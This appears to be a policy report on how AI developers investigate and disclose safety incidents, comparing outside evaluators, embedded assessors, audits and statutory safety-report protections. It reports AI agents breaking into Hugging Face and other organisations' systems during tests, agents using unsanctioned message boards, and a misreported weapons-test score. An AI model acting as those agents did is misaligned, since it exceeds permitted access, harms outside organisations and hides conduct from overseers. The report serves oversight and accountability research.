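ACC advises in-house lawyers to identify employees with special knowledge and hold exit interviews with potential witnesses, because conversations after they leave may not be protected by privilege. An exit interview could preserve a finding that would otherwise be lost when a researcher leaves. But if the interview is privileged, the researcher's successor may never see the notes, so the engineers need their own handover meeting and their own record of it.

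### Five AI companies compared

The five companies differ in corporate structure as well as in legal exposure and staff turnover. OpenAI has moved its planned share offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026, as Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) reports, and SpaceX listed its shares that June. In the table, the percentages are SignalFire's two-year retention rates, and the ratios are Zeki's figures for hires per departure. "No data" means that evidence is missing, not that nothing happened.

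| Company | Listing | Corporate form | Main proceedings | Retention data | Notable safety departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlisted | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | California lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack; FTC investigation | 67 per cent; 5.7 to 1 in 2025 | Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, dismissed in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Listed November 2026 | Founders control ordinary votes; a trust elects most directors | FTC investigation | 80 per cent; 22 to 1 in 2025 | Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, both 2026 |
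| Google | Parent company Alphabet is listed | DeepMind is part of a larger group | No data on current AI safety cases | 78 per cent; about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026 (DeepMind only) | No data |
| Meta | Listed | AI work is part of a larger company | Lawsuits by young users and school districts | 64 per cent; 3 to 1 in 2025 | No data on AI safety staff |
| xAI | Parent company SpaceX is listed | Wholly owned subsidiary | Devin Kim's lawsuit over his dismissal | No data | Devin Kim, 2025; Jimmy Ba, 2026 |

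The hiring ratios depend on how fast a lab is growing as well as on its turnover. If two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them, the one that hires 1,000 has a ratio of 10 to 1 and the one that hires 200 has a ratio of 2 to 1, although both lost the same share of their original staff. Part of the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind therefore reflects Anthropic's faster growth. In SignalFire's older figures, which measure retention directly, the two companies are only two percentage points apart.

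There is no comparable figure for xAI. Half its founders had left by February 2026, barely three years after its launch, but a few founders are a poor guide to how long ordinary engineers stay. The departures of Ba and Kim matter more for a particular dispute. Ba led AI safety at the company, according to Observer, and Kim alleges that Ba fired him. Both men can now be questioned as outsiders, but neither is still at xAI to decide what it should test.

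Named departures can't serve as a rate either, because they include only the cases that reached the press, and the people involved left for different reasons. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Coxon appeared at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on self-improving AI. That shows he disagreed with the industry's direction, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic had suppressed a test result. Legal cases are also uneven evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed, so a company that revealed less might face fewer proceedings.

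How much of a company's business depends on AI affects which findings its investors are likely to hear about. Anthropic's Claude models are its main source of income, so a danger serious enough to stop a release would probably matter to its shareholders. Alphabet and Meta have very large advertising businesses, and SpaceX launches rockets. At one of those companies, the same danger could be just as serious for the public but affect too little of the business to require disclosure.

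These structures also change quickly. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) examined OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when all three were private start-ups. Since then, OpenAI has reorganised, one of the others has listed its shares, and the other has become part of a listed company. If OpenAI goes ahead with its share offering in 2027, it will have to disclose its major lawsuits to investors, who will be able to sue if it misleads them about safety.

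## Can findings be investigated and shared without relying on legal privilege?

Instead of relying on legal privilege, a company can write an account of a safety finding for publication, bring in outside evaluators, or have an auditor report to the board. In medicine, aviation and a few other fields, statutes protect some safety reports whether or not a lawyer asked for them. All these methods involve some secrecy, but they differ in who sees the full result and who decides what everyone else sees.

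### Two inquiries meant for publication

OpenAI ran its own investigation after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outside researchers published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

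The outside team consisted of two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and two return visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers.

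OpenAI also decided what the team could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the excluded questions: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. But according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

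OpenAI made little use of its right to redact. Except where the team noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, according to the opening statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The narrow scope limited the inquiry far more than the redactions did. An engagement letter can limit a law firm's investigation in the same way, but here readers could see which questions OpenAI had ruled out, which they could not do for WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal.

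METR took no payment, but a commenter in the forum discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that METR's access to future incidents still depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic published the results of its own investigation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

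In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected its first and disclosed much that a lawyer preparing for lawsuits would probably have advised it to withhold. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic now said that the models had ignored evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also said that its pre-release checks had given no warning and that it could not identify a single root cause, and it released the transcript of the most worrying incident.

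Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome of such an assessment, and its own model did much of the searching. It therefore agreed to let METR investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the incident period. METR had far less freedom at OpenAI. The fourth incident is good evidence for outside review, because preparing files for METR exposed a gap in Anthropic's search before METR reported anything.

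Anthropic's case is also better evidence than OpenAI's on whether companies will volunteer bad news. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face was an outside victim that could have gone public itself, whereas Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. But both companies published when break-ins by AI agents were already in the news. Neither case shows that a developer would disclose a misreported test that no outsider had noticed.

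### What embedded assessors can see and publish

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the company and has some right to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

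The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms for Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those for Apollo Research come mainly from the announcement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and those for Transluce come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
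|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Assessing risks, incidents and company practices | Testing whether models could secretly work against their developer | Reviewing the company's own alignment tests |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Selected models and data; free discussion only with approved staff | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
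| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined material | Confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can say about it | Can publicly question a redaction | Can explain how redactions affect the conclusions | Can say whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

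The ban on privileged information is understandable, because a company that shows its lawyers' work to an outsider risks waiving privilege. But the ban means that embedded assessors can't make up for the secrecy of a privileged investigation. If the misreported weapons test had happened at a company with Anthropic's terms, METR could have read the test log and perhaps rescored the test, but it could not have read the researcher's memo to the general counsel. METR could also have used the engineers' own account of the faulty script, if they had written one. If only the lawyers had investigated, METR would have had to work out the explanation for itself.

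Companies can withhold as much from the public by claiming trade secrecy as by claiming privilege. In November METR published a study, separate from its embedded role, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others speed up too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't apply to showing it to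 a regulator or the board.

OpenAI's terms are tighter on conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

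In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which Transluce says it does not have. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which is just as useful for informing the board. Directors would then know what the public version leaves out, including results on internal-only models, which Transluce can't publish. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

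Companies also want time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for a chance to fix problems before assessors published them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". Security researchers commonly give software makers the same chance, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That reason does not justify delaying a corrected test score, which would help attackers little.

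The other two agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

### Internal audit and compliance reviews

Internal auditors could check that. They are employees, but they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, not to the managers whose work they examine. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that such a team could give directors a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that senior managers can capture the team and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practice. The White House Accord calls for both a team of this kind and an outside auditor.

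In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether the developer has kept to its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but note that the reviews could also leak sensitive information and damage the company's reputation. The researchers describe minimal and more ambitious versions, which differ in what the reviewer can see and how much the company publishes. In the weapons-test case, a reviewer who saw only the release report would see that 11 per cent was below the 25 per cent limit and conclude that the company had complied.

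People suing the company can usually get these reports, and an auditor's report consists largely of the kind of written recommendations that lawyers in the breach study feared. A company also can't count on a special privilege for self-criticism. A few American courts have recognised one since a hospital case in 1970, but in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992) the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews. The court reasoned that companies would carry out such reviews even without the privilege, because preventing accidents helps them avoid lawsuits.

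The fear is partly justified, but a company can record why it rejected or postponed a recommendation, which is better evidence of care than having no list. Federal evidence rules also stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, although courts often admit the investigation that led to it. A written audit also helps directors when shareholders accuse them of having no system for monitoring safety. Nobody appears to have measured whether either kind of review makes AI developers safer, so the case for them rests on experience in other industries.

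### What happened where statutes protect safety reports

Some legislatures have protected safety reports directly, which removes one reason to involve a lawyer. The table shows four American schemes.

| Scheme | Who investigates | Who receives the result | What is protected | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Hospital and a federally listed safety organisation | The safety organisation | Analysis prepared for that organisation | Medical records and records kept for other purposes |
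| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | NASA | NASA, then the industry without names | The reporter's identity; use of the report to impose penalties | Accidents and crimes |
| State environmental audit laws (from 1993) | Company | Often only the company | The audit report | Data the law already requires |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Company | Federal cybersecurity agency | The report, and documents made solely to prepare it | The underlying records |

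The aviation reporting scheme began after a failure to share a finding. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The aviation regulator started the scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

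NASA has since received about two million reports, so pilots and other aviation workers do use the scheme. The total doesn't measure how many mistakes they keep to themselves, and the chance to avoid a penalty may encourage reporting as much as confidentiality does. The scheme hides little serious misconduct, because it excludes crimes and accidents and the regulator can still punish a violation it discovers in another way.

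Hospitals are a less encouraging example. The health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14 per cent of the harm to older patients in October 2008, just before the federal scheme began operating. The main reason was that staff did not think of the events as reportable, which legal protection does not change. In 2019 the inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a safety organisation. Of those, 80 per cent said its feedback had helped prevent further harm, though this figure reflects the hospitals' opinions rather than measured harm.

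Some hospitals also tried to use the statute to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida rejected such claims in 2014 and 2017, respectively. An AI statute would need the same limit, so that a developer could not make a required incident record confidential by filing a copy with a protected body.

State laws that made environmental audits privileged come closest to testing whether secrecy alone encourages companies to look for problems. Oregon passed the first in 1993, and many states followed. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that factories in those states carried out more audits than factories elsewhere. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privilege and instead reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Many companies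 came forward, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that they mostly disclosed minor violations, such as faulty record-keeping. The companies may have hidden serious violations, or they may have had few to report.

Inspections seem to have mattered more than confidentiality. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action. In a later study, the same researchers found that compliance improved at facilities that reported themselves and promised to monitor their own compliance. An AI developer may likewise volunteer more information when it expects an official to check.

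The cyber laws address the risk of waiving privilege, which is why companies keep their lawyers' reports from regulators. Under the 2022 act, filing a required incident report does not waive any privilege, and nobody can obtain the report, or drafts written solely for it, through a lawsuit. Congress left the details to the federal cybersecurity agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for final rules, so there is little evidence yet of any effect. A 2015 law had a similar clause for companies that voluntarily shared information about threats. That clause removed a legal objection to sharing without giving anyone a reason to share. The homeland security department's inspector general found that sharing through the main federal system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing.

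### Pairing protection with compulsory disclosure

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose making documents written in response to a cyberattack confidential, whether or not a lawyer directed the work. In return, the company would have to hand over specified forensic evidence and analysis, so it could not use the protection to hide the basic facts. Investigators could then write frank reports for the company's engineers, and the company would have less reason to send everything through its lawyers.

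The proposal is about cyberattacks, but both parts of it can be tried on the AI cases. The items in the table are one possible version and do not come from the researchers.

| Case | What would stay confidential | What the company would have to disclose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Frank criticism of the safeguards | Agents' logs, safeguards in place, warnings and their dates | The company could choose a narrow period |
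| Anthropic's four incidents | Early theories about the models' behaviour | Transcripts, systems entered, the configuration error | The first search missed an incident |
| The misreported weapons test | The engineers' analysis of the scoring fault | Test log, both scores, dates, other models scored with the script | No accident has happened |

The Anthropic case suits the proposal best. Anthropic's July explanation was a reasonable early interpretation, but it turned out to be too favourable. Protection would let staff write down early guesses like this and revise them. Anthropic would still have had to hand over the transcripts that contradicted the guess, and a duty to update its disclosures would have covered the fourth incident.

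For the Hugging Face attack, the law would have to specify what evidence OpenAI must disclose, so that the company could not negotiate the scope. If OpenAI could limit disclosure to one week of July, as it did with METR, it would get confidentiality for its analysis and still control most of the facts. Complete logs would contain trade secrets and more text than any regulator could read, but a regulator could receive them in confidence, choose its own samples and let an evaluator such as METR search the rest. In July, METR had already urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

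Injured users could lose access to the company's analysis under this arrangement. If the new protection covered the engineers' report, the customer in the weapons-test case would get the log and both scores but would have to pay an expert to work out what went wrong. That loss is worth accepting if the company would otherwise have written no report, but not if its engineers would have written one anyway. AI engineers write a lot in their ordinary work, so the protection should cover only analysis done after a finding and leave existing records open, as the patient-safety law does.

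Existing AI laws require some disclosure but don't protect developers' privilege or keep their reports out of lawsuits. The EU code requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident, and California and New York require a short statement. The two states could add a clause like the one in the 2022 cyber law, which says that reporting does not waive privilege and that nobody can use the report in a lawsuit. Developers would then have less reason to keep the statement short.

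The weapons test is harder because those duties apply only after an incident. A legislature could require disclosure whenever a model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's own safety policy, or whenever the developer corrects a safety score it has already reported. The first rule would give developers a reason to set their thresholds high or describe them vaguely. The second rule would avoid that problem, but it could make developers reluctant to recheck their old scores, unless the regulator or an outside auditor could recheck them too.
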